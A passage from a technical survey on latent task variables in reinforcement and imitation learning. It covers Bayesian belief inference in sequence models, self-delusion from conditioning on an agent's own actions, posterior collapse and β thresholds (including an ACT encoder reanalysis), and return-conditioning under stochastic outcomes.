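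They could also compare the agent's behaviour with the exact Bayes-optimal policy. Four of 20 training runs learned that policy exactly, and the others came very close. A recurrent policy trained without a decoder never matched it exactly. From the third episode on, the agent's average return equalled that of a policy told the goal's position. The Bayes-optimal policy reached that level in the second episode, and posterior sampling reached it in the sixth.

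The evidence about z is weaker for the simulated robots. When a robot had to run left or right, z settled within a few steps, and its coordinates changed sign between the two tasks. But Zintgraf and colleagues trained z to predict only rewards on all the robot tasks, even for the walker with varying physics, because this worked better. They suggest training a separate network to predict the true task from z, to see what the agent believes, but they didn't do it. Their evidence therefore doesn't establish that the walker's z represents its dynamics.

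### Sequence models that infer z without being asked to

A sequence model trained on many tasks can learn to infer z with no separate encoder, since the best prediction from a history already weights each value of z by its probability. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how small transformers do this. Bayes' rule works one observation at a time, but attention processes the whole history in parallel. The paper finds that intermediate layers hold a constrained version of the belief, which later layers turn into the correct one. (Beliefs about goals can likewise be read from a model's activations.)

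Good predictions alone don't show that a model infers hidden dynamics or tasks. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so tests on language can't separate Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts. The paper instead uses problems with a known posterior and too many cases to memorise.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover the belief from the model's own continuations. In the floor example, one would give the model a single slip, have it continue the walk for several hundred steps, and repeat this a thousand times. If its belief is correct, about 83% of the continuations should slip on roughly half their steps, and the rest on roughly a tenth. The exact chance that the next step slips is 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.1 ≈ 0.43. A model whose continuations all slipped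 on 43% of their steps could give the same next-step probability, but it would believe in a third kind of floor.

In Aswadi and colleagues' simplest experiment, a transformer was given a sequence of 5 ones and 27 zeros, and the belief they recovered about the frequency of ones closely matched the exact posterior. For a regression problem with eight training tasks, the model's prior was concentrated on those eight. When the model was given data from an unfamiliar task, the recovered belief matched neither the exact posterior over the eight tasks nor the one over all possible tasks. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the model departs from both posteriors or the assumptions behind their method fail in this case.

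In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the two properties from the floor example on transformers that choose between options with unknown average rewards. An earlier theoretical result suggested that one of these models, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, performs posterior sampling if it has unlimited data and a flexible enough network. They made two changes that should not affect the choice: reordering the history, and replacing individual rewards while keeping each option's total the same. For two variants that also predict rewards, they checked whether the choice probabilities stayed the same on average as the model continued its own history.

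The models failed every test of the first kind and all but two of the second, yet some earned almost as much reward as exact posterior sampling. Making the network insensitive to order guaranteed that it would pass the reordering test, but it still failed the others. With 5,000 samples per test, even small deviations count as failures. The results therefore rule out exact posterior sampling but don't show how much the errors matter in practice.

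A model that predicts well may not have recovered the physical parameters. *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs* (2026) gives the example of a birth–death process, where a transformer can predict trajectories although the data don't uniquely determine the original parameters. (Growth of 2% a year fits births of 3% and deaths of 1%, but also births of 5% and deaths of 3%.) A comparison with exact Bayes should therefore use only the combinations of parameters that the data determine.

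### Calibration

A belief is calibrated if events it gives an 83% probability happen 83% of the time. In 1,000 walks, 500 would be on ice and 500 on dry floors, and 250 of the icy walks and 50 of the dry ones would begin with a slip. Ice is therefore present in 250 of the 300 walks that begin with a slip, or about 83%, which matches the belief.

An agent that always gives ice a probability of one half is also calibrated, because half the floors are icy. A calibration test must therefore be paired with a score that rewards informative beliefs, such as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the agent gives to the true floor. After one step, the constant belief scores 0.693 and the exact belief scores 0.591, where lower is better.

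Calibration also holds only for the mix of environments in the test. If one floor in ten is icy, the correct probability of ice after one slip is 0.36. An agent trained where half the floors are icy would still estimate 0.83.

### Changing the physics in mid-episode

If z follows the dynamics, changing them during an episode should change z. How quickly z should change depends on what the agent assumes.

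Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on a dry floor and slips on the first two. The floor then turns to ice, and the agent slips on every other step, starting with the first. If the agent assumes that the floor never changes, exact Bayesian updating raises the probability of ice above one half only at the 13th icy step, because the new evidence must outweigh all the earlier evidence for a dry floor. If the agent instead assumes a 1% chance of a change at each step, the probability passes one half at the fifth icy step. A slow response can therefore be a correct inference from a wrong assumption. Comparing a model's belief with the exact belief under each assumption shows whether the model's assumption or its inference is wrong.

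Sequence models can learn to account for changes in the process that generates their data. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and recurrent networks on sequences whose hidden parameter switches at unmarked points. The networks closely approximated known Bayes-optimal algorithms for such data.

In *Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering* (2026), a simulated pusher moves a block whose mass can change abruptly, along with the strength and direction of the push. The method detected 29 of 30 of these changes but completed the task in only 70% of those episodes, compared with 93% under normal physics. According to the paper, averaging over a fixed window of past steps slows recovery because the window mixes observations from before and after the change.

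A test also needs episodes without a change, because a belief that changes constantly would otherwise pass. *RoboAda* (2026) includes this control for a robot whose commands produce only 30%, 50% or 70% of the intended movement. The estimate of this percentage reached the true value within four to six short batches of actions, and it stayed at 100% when nothing was wrong. Inferring the values closed 91% of the performance gap between a robot that doesn't adapt and one that is told the true values.

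*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) uses a different check. It gives the belief that a robot formed on one door to the policy for another door that has a different shape but opens the same way. The belief still helped, which indicates that it encodes how a door opens and not just details of the first attempt.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An agent can update its belief correctly on every observation and still go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence about z. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and explain it with a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog.

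Let z be the number of the box with the prize, with each value equally likely. In the demonstrations, an expert knows z and always opens the right box. A sequence model trained on them learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Now the model plays by itself, without knowing z. It samples an action from its own predictions and happens to choose box 1. If it then conditions on that action as it would on the expert's, it computes

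$$p(z=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1 .$$

The model now assigns probability 1 to a prize, but the true probability is one half. If it had chosen box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to a prize there.

The expert's choice was evidence because it depended on z. The model's choice was random, so it had the same probability, one half, whichever box held the prize:

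$$p(z=1\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12 .$$

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. Seeing that the sprinkler has run for ten minutes is evidence about the season, but switching it on for ten minutes is not.

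| Event | Belief that box 1 holds the prize | Predicted chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opens box 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model picks box 1 and conditions on its choice | 1 | 1, which is wrong |
| Model picks box 1 and treats its choice as an intervention | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Once there is an observation o, the two rules are

$$p(z\mid a,o)\propto p(z)\,p(a\mid z)\,p(o\mid z,a),\qquad p(z\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto p(z)\,p(o\mid z,a).$$

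The two rules differ only in the factor p(a | z), which the second omits. The agent learns from the results of its action under both rules, but under the second it learns nothing from its choice of action.

Observations don't always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice among five slot machines, where the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, by three. If the model also conditions on its choice as if the expert had made it, it multiplies those odds by six. The odds therefore double after a loss, and the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 0.2 to 0.33. With the intervention rule, which updates only on the loss, the probability falls to 0.08.

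In one of three runs with conditioning, the model never tried the best machine and played the same wrong one in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times in all. In another, it also settled mostly on a wrong machine. In all three runs with interventions, the model chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds. These short runs are only illustrations, but the doubling explains why the model gets stuck.

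PEARL and variBAD learn by acting. VariBAD's decoder predicts states and rewards given the actions, but not the actions themselves, so its objective has no factor p(a | z), consistent with the intervention rule. The risk of treating a model's own actions as evidence about z is greatest for sequence models that predict both actions and observations and then generate the actions. Conditioning on a desired return can mislead a model in the same way, and can also confuse luck with skill.

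### A training remedy, and when none is needed

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model to treat its own actions as interventions. The method requires an expert to be present during training.

1. Draw z and show it to the expert, but not to the model.
2. Have the model output a probability for each action, and sample its action from them.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done, and penalise the model by −log of the probability it gave to that action. Then discard the expert's answer.
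4. Carry out the model's own action and add it to the history. Training doesn't adjust the model through this sampled action.
5. Penalise the model's prediction of the resulting observation in the usual way, and repeat from step 2.

Ortega and colleagues call step 3 counterfactual teaching and step 5 factual teaching. The model chose the actions in the histories without seeing z, so these actions add no information about z beyond what the earlier history contains. The model still learns from the expert's answers what to do once the observations have revealed z. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum predicts the expert's next action with all past actions treated as interventions.

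Recorded demonstrations alone aren't enough. If the model picks box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because it may come from a game with a different z. More recordings don't solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues described as open in 2021. They argue that a solution needs assumptions about what the hidden variable could be.

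In many settings, the problem disappears or is small:

- If the model can see z, for example because the boxes are transparent, its action adds no information, and both rules give the same prediction.
- If observations soon make z clear, the false evidence from the actions has little effect.
- If z doesn't influence both the expert's actions and their results, there is nothing to be deluded about. In the two-door room, z affects only which way the walker turns. A model that turns left at random and then predicts that it will keep going to the red door is correct.

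A direct test for self-delusion is to choose the model's action by coin flip and read its prediction before showing it the outcome. In the prize-or-frog game, the predicted chance of a prize should remain one half.

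## Checking that the model uses the variable

A model can predict trajectories well while its decoder ignores z. Interpreting z is then pointless, even if its values form clear clusters when plotted, so the check for posterior collapse comes before any test of what z represents.

### Why a model may leave z empty

In the two-door example, an autoregressive decoder (one that receives the history) needs information about the door only at step five. Recording the door in z therefore removes 0.693 nats from the loss and adds β times as much. The two changes cancel at β = 1, but at β = 10 the loss rises by 6.24 nats.

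Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*, also describe how, for a latent that informs a single step, the improvement in prediction only offsets the KL penalty. They suggest that a latent that informs several steps can do better, because the model incurs the penalty once and benefits repeatedly. This is possible only if the decoder fails to get the same information from the history. With a perfect decoder, the improvements at the separate steps add up to the mutual information between z and the trajectory, and the KL term is never smaller than that. Consistent with this, the KL term in their own image models fell to almost nothing within a few thousand training steps without a further remedy, even when the encoder inferred each latent from the part of the image still to come.

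These sums assume that z has two values. A Gaussian z does worse. Wang (2026), in *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?*, starts from the cost of a code with mean μ and standard deviation s,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,s^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)=\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+s^2-1-\log s^2\right),$$

which grows without limit as the code gets narrower. Suppose the encoder puts the red door at −0.866 and the blue door at +0.866, with s = 0.5. This costs 0.693 nats, but the two bells overlap, and the sign of z gives the wrong door about 4% of the time. A perfect decoder saves only 0.59 nats with such a z, so the code is worth its cost only if β is below about 0.85. If the prior is instead a mixture with one component for each door, Wang shows that a code matching its component costs at most 0.693 nats, however narrow it is.

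Whether the model uses z also depends on the decoder's other inputs. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, derive the exact condition for a linear model whose decoder receives an input besides z. The condition concerns the part of the output that remains after the best linear prediction from that input. The model encodes a direction of this remainder in z only if the variance along it exceeds βη², where η² is the decoder's noise variance. With doors at −1 and +1 and a decoder that receives only the starting point besides z, the remaining variance is 1, so z records the door if βη² is below 1. If the decoder also receives the final state, nothing remains and z stays empty at any β. Dang and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear networks that complete a handwritten digit from one quarter of the image, where collapse was worst for the digit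 whose missing parts were easiest to predict.

Training can also miss a solution that uses z and would score better. He, Spokoyny and colleagues observed this on synthetic sequences in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019). At the start of training, z is unrelated to the data. The decoder begins to depend on z, but the encoder still outputs nearly the same distribution for every sequence. This widens the gap between the encoder's output and the true posterior, which lowers the variational bound. The decoder can close the gap by ignoring z again, after which small changes to either network no longer improve the bound.

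### A threshold for keeping distinct behaviours

Datres and colleagues derive a limit on β from the penalty on information. Suppose demonstrators choose among K equally likely behaviours in the same situation, and the decoder, given the encoder's z, reproduces the wrong one with probability ρ. The limit follows in three steps.

1. The behaviour influences z only through the recorded action, and the reconstruction depends on the behaviour only through z. Information can only be lost along this chain. By Fano's inequality, which relates errors to missing information, z must therefore carry at least

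$$b(\rho)=\log K-H_b(\rho)-\rho\log(K-1)$$

 nats about the action, where $H_b(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$.

2. The KL term is at least as large as this information.
3. A collapsed model has a KL term of zero and some loss C. The best model can't have a higher loss than C, and its reconstruction loss can't be negative, so β times its KL term is at most C.

Together these give β ≤ C / b(ρ). For the two doors and an error rate of one in ten, b is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats and C is 0.693, so the limit is 1.88. The true threshold in this example is 1. The limit is higher because step 3 treats the remaining reconstruction loss as zero. A β above the limit therefore rules out the desired accuracy, but a β below it does not guarantee it.

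Datres and colleagues tested the limit on simulated navigation. In a task called Circle there are two ways round the obstacles, and in Sequential two such choices in a row make four routes. The policy receives one picture at the start and outputs all 60 steps at once. For an error rate of one in ten, the limits are 1.25 for Circle and 0.365 for Sequential. (The reconstruction loss is an absolute error rather than a log probability, so these values of β are on a different scale from those for the two doors.)

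| Task | β | KL term (nats) | Information about the route (nats) | Wrong route reconstructed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.001 | 2.627 | 0.693 | 0% | 77% |
| Circle | 0.01 | 1.246 | 0.691 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Circle | 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.566 | 5% | 90% |
| Circle | 0.312 | 0.110 | 0.108 | 31% | 17% |
| Circle | 0.623 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Sequential | 0.01 | 1.437 | 1.268 | 4% | 94% |
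| Sequential | 0.02 | 0.890 | 0.856 | 22% | 73% |
| Sequential | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0% |

No run violated the inequality, but Sequential collapsed completely at about a ninth of its limit. The limit is therefore more useful for ruling out a setting than for choosing one. To choose β, Datres and colleagues take one run that keeps the routes apart, with reconstruction loss R and KL term D, and compute (C − R)/D. Below this value, that run's solution has a lower total loss than the collapsed one. Halving it for safety gives 0.125 for Circle and 0.0138 for Sequential. All runs below these values met the target, though this is a weak test because they include the runs used for the calculation. A simpler warning sign during training is a KL term that settles below b(ρ), because the run then can't reach the desired accuracy.

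They also trained a surgical robot on 90 demonstrations of grasping tissue on either side of a sensitive area. A policy without a latent variable averaged the two approaches and went into the sensitive area in all 20 trials. A policy with a latent variable, a β of 0.01 and a learned prior succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and used both sides. But another latent-variable policy, trained with a different penalty, also succeeded in 17 of 20, even though it always chose the same side. So the success rate alone couldn't show whether z encoded the choice of side.

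Many standard benchmarks contain little variation in behaviour for z to encode. The estimated number of distinct behaviours per situation was between 1.0 and 1.25 on all five simulated benchmarks that Datres and colleagues examined. A latent with a fixed prior still raised success from 93.6% to 97.1% on one of them (LIBERO) and from 57.7% to 68.7% on another (Meta-World). On a kitchen task with the state as input, it lowered the average number of completed goals from 2.76 to 1.78 out of four. Where the latent helped on such data, the reason is probably not that it preserved choices between behaviours. The noise that a sampled z adds during training may explain the improvement instead.

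### What to measure, and what each measurement can miss

The KL term, in nats, is the easiest quantity to measure. An average near zero means z carries almost no information, but a large average may come mostly from mismatch with the prior. When He et al. trained a text model while gradually raising β, the KL term rose early in training but the estimated information stayed small, and the model eventually collapsed.

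A coordinate of z is called an active unit if the encoder's mean for it has a variance above 0.01 across the data. This definition doesn't account for the noise around the mean. With means of ±0.2 for the two doors and a standard deviation of 0.98, the coordinate is active, but the sign of a sample gives the right door only 58% of the time. With means of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the coordinate is inactive, although the sign gives the right door almost always. The number of active units also depends on how z is rotated. Dang and colleagues show that a linear encoder with fixed, equal variances may transmit only a few directions but spread them over all the coordinates, so that none looks collapsed.

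Neither measurement involves the decoder. To find out whether the decoder uses z, one can keep it fixed and compare its reconstruction error for three inputs: a z sampled from the encoder, a z of zero, and a z taken from another trajectory. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, expresses the comparison with zero as a percentage:

$$\text{z-advantage}=\frac{E_{\text{zero}}-E_{\text{sample}}}{E_{\text{zero}}}\times100\%.$$

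Setting z to zero can raise the error simply because the input is unfamiliar, if the decoder seldom received zero in training. Shuffling z between trajectories avoids this because every value is a typical one. But if 95% of walkers go to the red door, shuffling changes the door for fewer than one walk in ten. Averaging the error over all steps can also hide an effect, because an autoregressive decoder needs the door at only one step in ten. A test should therefore also report the error at the steps where the choice is still open.

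When all these numbers are near zero, the test may be too insensitive to detect an effect of z. A positive control checks for this by running the same code on a model in which z should matter. If the control's numbers are also near zero, the original result is not evidence that the model ignores z.

### The encoder in Action Chunking Transformers

Action Chunking Transformers (ACT) is a widely used method for learning robot manipulation from demonstrations. The policy uses camera images and joint positions to predict a chunk of 100 successive actions at once. During training, an encoder receives the demonstrated chunk and the joint positions, but not the images, and outputs a Gaussian over a latent variable z of 32 numbers. This "style variable" is meant to represent differences between demonstrations. When the robot acts, ACT sets z to zero, the mean of the prior.

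The 2023 paper that introduced ACT reported that removing the encoder cut average success from 35.3% to 2% on two simulated tasks with human demonstrations: passing a cube from one gripper to the other, and inserting a peg into a socket. Since z is always zero in use, the encoder could have helped only through its effect on training. The paper didn't give the training length, number of runs or uncertainty for this comparison. One of its authors later wrote that this part of the model "might not matter much".

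Kang repeated the ablation in the original code. The table gives the difference in success averaged over both tasks. Each pair is one run with the encoder and one without it.

| Comparison | Encoder's advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Published ablation | +33.3 |
| 10,000 training steps, compressed images, 3 pairs | −19.1 |
| 10,000 steps, original images, 10 pairs | +3.3 (95% interval −7.0 to 13.6) |
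| 100,000 steps, original images, 3 pairs | +3.9 (95% interval −3.7 to 11.5) |

The compressed images came from a public release that had converted them to video. On these images, the success rate was 26.0% with the encoder and 45.2% without it, the reverse of the published order. On the original images, the difference was small. The intervals exclude a drop as large as the published one from removing the encoder under these settings, but they are consistent with the encoder being moderately helpful or moderately harmful.

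Some of the instability comes from which saved version of a policy is tested. The original code picks the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. That loss includes the weighted KL term only when the policy has the encoder, so the code selects the two policies by different criteria. In one set of cube-passing runs with compressed images, success was 4.4 points higher with the encoder for the final versions, but 4.1 points lower for the selected ones. The way the robot carries out its predictions also affected success. Averaging overlapping chunks raised success without the encoder by 15.6 points in the shorter runs, and lowered it by 3.6 points with the encoder. Without the encoder, success stayed well above 2% in all of these settings, and the cause of the published drop remains unknown.

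### What ACT's latent carries

The default β in ACT is 10, and the trained models have a reconstruction error of about 0.09. Storing a choice between two equally likely options in z without error would add at least 6.93 to the loss. Removing all the reconstruction error would lower the loss by only 0.09, so the loss is lower when z carries no information.

Kang's measurements agree. On the cube-passing task at the default β, no unit was active between step 50 and step 100,000, and sampled values of z barely reduced the error. In six runs with the original code and images, replacing z with zero or shuffling it between chunks changed the held-out error by less than 1%, the margin Kang had set in advance.

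Even if the decoder ignores the encoder's output, the encoder might still help by adding noise to training. To test this, Kang replaced the encoder's output with random noise. The success rate on the cube task was 74.0% with noise, 74.4% with the encoder and 74.2% with neither. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

Lowering β did not help at first. One run at each of five values from 10 down to 0.001 still produced no active units, and at 0.001 the KL term was about 0.002 nats. The KL penalty can't fully explain this, because at β = 0.001 encoding a binary choice adds only 0.0007 to the loss, less than a hundredth of the reconstruction error. Perhaps the human demonstrations contain few choices that the images don't already reveal, or the encoder failed to learn the code.

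The positive controls show that the test works. On PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, two of the 32 units were active at β = 0.01, and z reduced the error by 14.4%. On the cube task with no KL penalty, z reduced the error by 84%.

To add a known choice to the data, Kang then used a program that generated 50 demonstrations and decided by coin flip whether each handover would be high or low. The demonstrated chunk given to the encoder shows the choice, but the decoder's images don't show it until the arms have moved. Even so, at β values of 0.001, 0.01 and 10, z had no active units and barely reduced the error. A classifier given the encoder's means identified 57–73% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the penalty, the classifier identified all of them, and z reduced the error early in the episode by 72%.

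With a much smaller penalty, β = 0.0001, the reduction varied from 0.2% to 70.7% across three runs. At β = 0.00001 it was between 75.8% and 83.3%, but the policies trained with that penalty succeeded less often than policies without an encoder. One likely reason is that their decoders had come to depend on z, which ACT sets to zero when the policy is used. In the model trained without a penalty, setting z to zero made the early error 3.6 times as large.

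### Informative, used and meaningful

A latent that reduces the error by 84% may still not represent a style. Kang checked this for the cube-passing model trained without a penalty by training probes, which are simple predictors, on the encoder's means. When the probes were trained to predict the timing, speed, smoothness and path length of whole demonstrations, the best R² on held-out demonstrations was 0.002, no better than always predicting the average. For the chunk that the encoder had received, R² was 0.61 for mean speed and 0.50 for a measure of jerkiness. The name "style" therefore isn't justified, because z described the next 100 movements rather than a manner that persists through a demonstration, though that description is very useful for decoding.

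For each model, the table shows signs that the latent variable carries information, alongside the benefit of using it. "Free bits", explained below, exempts part of the KL term from the penalty.

| Model | Information in the encoder's means | Error reduction from z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube task, β = 10 | No active units | About 0 | Practically empty |
| Cube task, β = 10 with free bits | Up to 32 active units | About 0 | Informative, not used |
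| Planted choice, β from 0.001 to 10 | Choice identified in 57–73% of cases | About 0 | Slightly informative, not used |
| PushT, β = 0.01 | 2 active units | 14.4% | Used; meaning untested |
| Cube task, no penalty | Chunk speed, R² 0.61 | 84% | Used, but not a style |
| Planted choice, no penalty | Choice identified every time | 72% | Used, and contains the choice |

Counting active units doesn't establish that the decoder uses them. In the free-bits model, the encoder's means varied with the input in up to 32 coordinates, but the decoder reconstructed the actions just as well without them. The encoder may have stored information the decoder already gets elsewhere, such as the joint positions.

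In the bottom row, the encoder's means contain the planted choice and the decoder uses z, but the decoder may be using something else in z. Without a penalty, z reduced the error even more on ordinary data, which had no planted choice, so details of the movement could account for most of the 72%. Changing only the part of z that encodes the choice would show whether the handover height changes with it.

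### Remedies for posterior collapse

Lowering β is the most direct remedy, and the navigation results above show that it can work well. The right value is hard to find because the amount of information in the latent can change abruptly with β. In He and colleagues' text models, trained on questions and answers from Yahoo, the KL term was zero at β = 0.8, 6.3 nats at 0.4 and 19.1 nats at 0.2. At 0.2, the model predicted new text worse than a model without a latent, with a loss of 332.2 nats per text compared with 328.0. Razavi and colleagues report that many of their attempts to reach a chosen amount of information ended in collapse or a very large KL term. HULC, whose plans went unused at β = 0.1, is another example of this difficulty.

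A common variant, called annealing, starts with a small β and raises it to 1 during training. On the Yahoo texts, the KL term still ended at zero. In Razavi and colleagues' image models, it collapsed as soon as β approached 1. This matches the two-door sum, since the penalty on information returns to full weight as β rises, and using the variable then scores no better than ignoring it.

With free bits, the loss doesn't penalize a coordinate's KL term until it exceeds a set allowance. This lets the encoder store information but doesn't make the decoder use it, as Kang's result shows. Razavi and colleagues also found the method sensitive to its settings, and attributed this to the abrupt change in the loss where the allowance ends.

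The δ-VAE restricts the encoder and prior so that they can never match exactly, which keeps the KL term above a chosen minimum δ. In the simplest version, the two have different fixed variances. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the encoder one of 0.5, the KL term is at least 0.318 nats, even if z carries no information about the door. Moving the encoder's means to ±0.5 adds only 0.125 nats to the KL term, while a perfect decoder can then reduce the reconstruction loss by 0.337 nats. Since the model can't avoid the 0.318, it does better by using z. The total KL term, 0.443 nats, is still larger than the reduction in reconstruction loss, so a model that could bring the KL term to zero by ignoring z would do so.

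Razavi and colleagues tested a version with a sequence of latents, in which neighbouring latents are correlated under the prior but independent under the encoder. It matched the same decoder without latents on two image datasets (2.83 and 3.77 bits per dimension) and was slightly worse on text, at 3.58 nats per token against 3.55. When they generated several images from the same latents, the images shared their background colour and layout but differed in detail, which indicates that the decoder used the latents. They could not have concluded this from the minimum KL term alone, because that term may consist entirely of mismatch between the encoder and the prior.

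He and colleagues keep the same objective but change the order of updates. Before each update of the decoder, they update the encoder until it stops improving, typically 30 to 100 times. They return to ordinary training when the estimated information in z stops rising, usually within five passes through the data. The results below, for two text datasets and one of handwritten characters, are averages over five runs.

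| Dataset | KL term, ordinary training | KL term, extra encoder updates | Loss on new data: ordinary / extra updates / no latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.0 | 5.6 | 329.0 / 328.2 / 328.0 |
| Yelp | 0.0 | 3.4 | 358.3 / 356.9 / 358.1 |
| OMNIGLOT | 1.5 | 2.5 | 89.41 / 89.05 / 89.73 |

The extra updates increased the use of z on every dataset and lowered the loss compared with ordinary training, but training took two to four times as long. On Yahoo, the model without a latent still did slightly better. The extra updates can only help find a solution that the objective already favours, so they would do little for ACT at β = 10. They might help at lower values of β, where Kang lists unequal learning speeds as one of the explanations not yet ruled out.

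Another option is to penalise only the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's output averaged over the data, so that z can carry information about each trajectory without penalty. Datres and colleagues show that such a penalty can be zero even when z identifies the behaviour perfectly. The difficulty then arises when the model is used, because z has to be drawn from the prior. Across their four navigation tasks, one model of this kind produced valid routes for 72% of values of z from the encoder but only 57% of those drawn from the prior. With the ordinary KL penalty, the figures were 65% and 61%.

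The gap was far larger on PushT with camera images. Three models trained with such a penalty reconstructed demonstrations about equally well from the encoder's z, but their scores in use differed. The score, which measures how well the block's final position overlaps the target, was 0.0004 with a fixed Gaussian prior, 0.44 with a learned prior, and 0.75 when training also matched z to the situation in which it occurred.

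## Checking for luck and background changes in the variable

During training, the encoder receives future steps of the trajectory, so it can store events in z that the agent did not choose, such as a slip on ice, a win at a slot machine or a person walking past the camera. The decoder may well use this information, so z can pass every check for posterior collapse even if it mostly encodes luck. This becomes a problem when someone interprets z as a goal, or sets z to a value that accompanied success in the recordings and expects the agent to succeed again.

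One quantity covers both luck and background changes. Let $h_t$ be the history up to and including the current state, $a_t$ the action, $r_t$ the reward and $s_{t+1}$ the next state. The leak at step t is

$$I(r_t,s_{t+1};\,z\mid h_t,a_t),$$

which is the information z adds about what happens next, beyond what the history and the action already provide.

Suppose the floor of the two-door room is slippery, and one walker in ten slides across to the other door after the turn. If z records the door the walker aimed for, it leaks nothing, because the slide is equally likely for both aims. But a z that records the door the walker reached leaks 0.325 nats, because it reveals whether the slide will happen.

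### Conditioning on the return

The simplest variable for a whole trajectory is its return, which needs no encoder. *Decision Transformer* (2021) uses a sequence model that receives the reward still to come at every step. When the user sets a high return, the model produces the actions that went with high returns in the recordings. In one example, a model trained only on random walks generated optimal paths when given the highest possible return.

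Conditioning on return works well if the actions alone determine the return. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, describe what happens when chance also affects it. Suppose one action gives a return of 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 10. Only the first action ever appears with a return of 100, so a model asked for 100 chooses it every time. Its average return is then 1, when it could have had 10 from the other action.

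Another example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. The recordings come from players who mostly chose the wrong machine.

| Arm | Share of pulls | Chance of a reward | Rewarded pulls, as a share of all pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Worse | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Half of the rewarded pulls were on each arm, so a model conditioned on a reward computes

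$$p(\text{better}\mid r=1)=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=0.5 .$$

Its average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is more than the recorded players' 0.18 but less than the 0.9 from always pulling the better arm. More recordings would not help, because it is trained to predict which arm was pulled given that the pull was rewarded, and the correct probability for each arm is 0.5.

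### The dichotomy of control

Yang and colleagues separate the agent's actions, which it controls, from the rewards and transitions that follow, which it does not. They train a policy to predict the recorded actions from the history and z, under the constraint that the leak is zero at every step, which they write as separate constraints for the reward and the next state. The table applies the zero-leak constraint to three possible variables for the bandit.

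| What z records | Leak (nats) | Highest average return predicted from z | Return when the policy uses that z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | 0.325 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The arm | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The constraint rules out the top row. Of the other two, recording the arm predicts the actions better, so training should prefer it.

Nobody can compute the leak exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it with a contest between networks:

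1. The encoder reads a stretch of the future, 20 steps in most of the experiments, and outputs a Gaussian over z.
2. The policy predicts the recorded actions from the history and z.
3. A scoring network receives the history, the action and z. It learns to give the actual reward and next state a higher score than ones drawn at random from the recordings.
4. The encoder changes so that the policy predicts better and the scoring network does worse.

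If z contains information about luck, that information helps the scoring network and increases the encoder's penalty. But any such information that the network fails to detect can stay in z.

The agent uses two further networks to choose z when it acts. One learns a prior over z given the starting state, and the other learns V(z), the average return of the recorded trajectories with that z. The agent samples many values of z from the prior and keeps the one with the highest V(z). Training fits the prior to the encoder but does not pull the encoder towards the prior, so the encoder has no KL penalty.

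### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues call a policy consistent for a given z if V(z) equals the average return it actually earns with that z. They prove consistency for every z that occurs in the data, and the proof is short. Among recorded trajectories with the same z,

$$p(\tau\mid z)=\prod_t p(a_t\mid h_t,z)\;p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,z).$$

If the leak is zero, the second factor doesn't depend on z and is the ordinary behaviour of the environment. The first factor is the policy, so the product is exactly the distribution of trajectories that the policy would produce by acting. The average return is therefore the same too.

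The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The leak is exactly zero after every history and action in the data.
- Rewards and transitions in the recordings follow the same probabilities as in the environment where the agent will act. This fails when demonstrators knew something that the record omits, as in the game behind self-delusion.
- The policy and V are perfect fits to the data.

Consistency also does not guarantee a good result. An empty z is consistent (see the bottom row of the table), but a model conditioned on it only imitates the average player. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem of combining good parts of different trajectories either.

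### Why tuning β cannot do the same job

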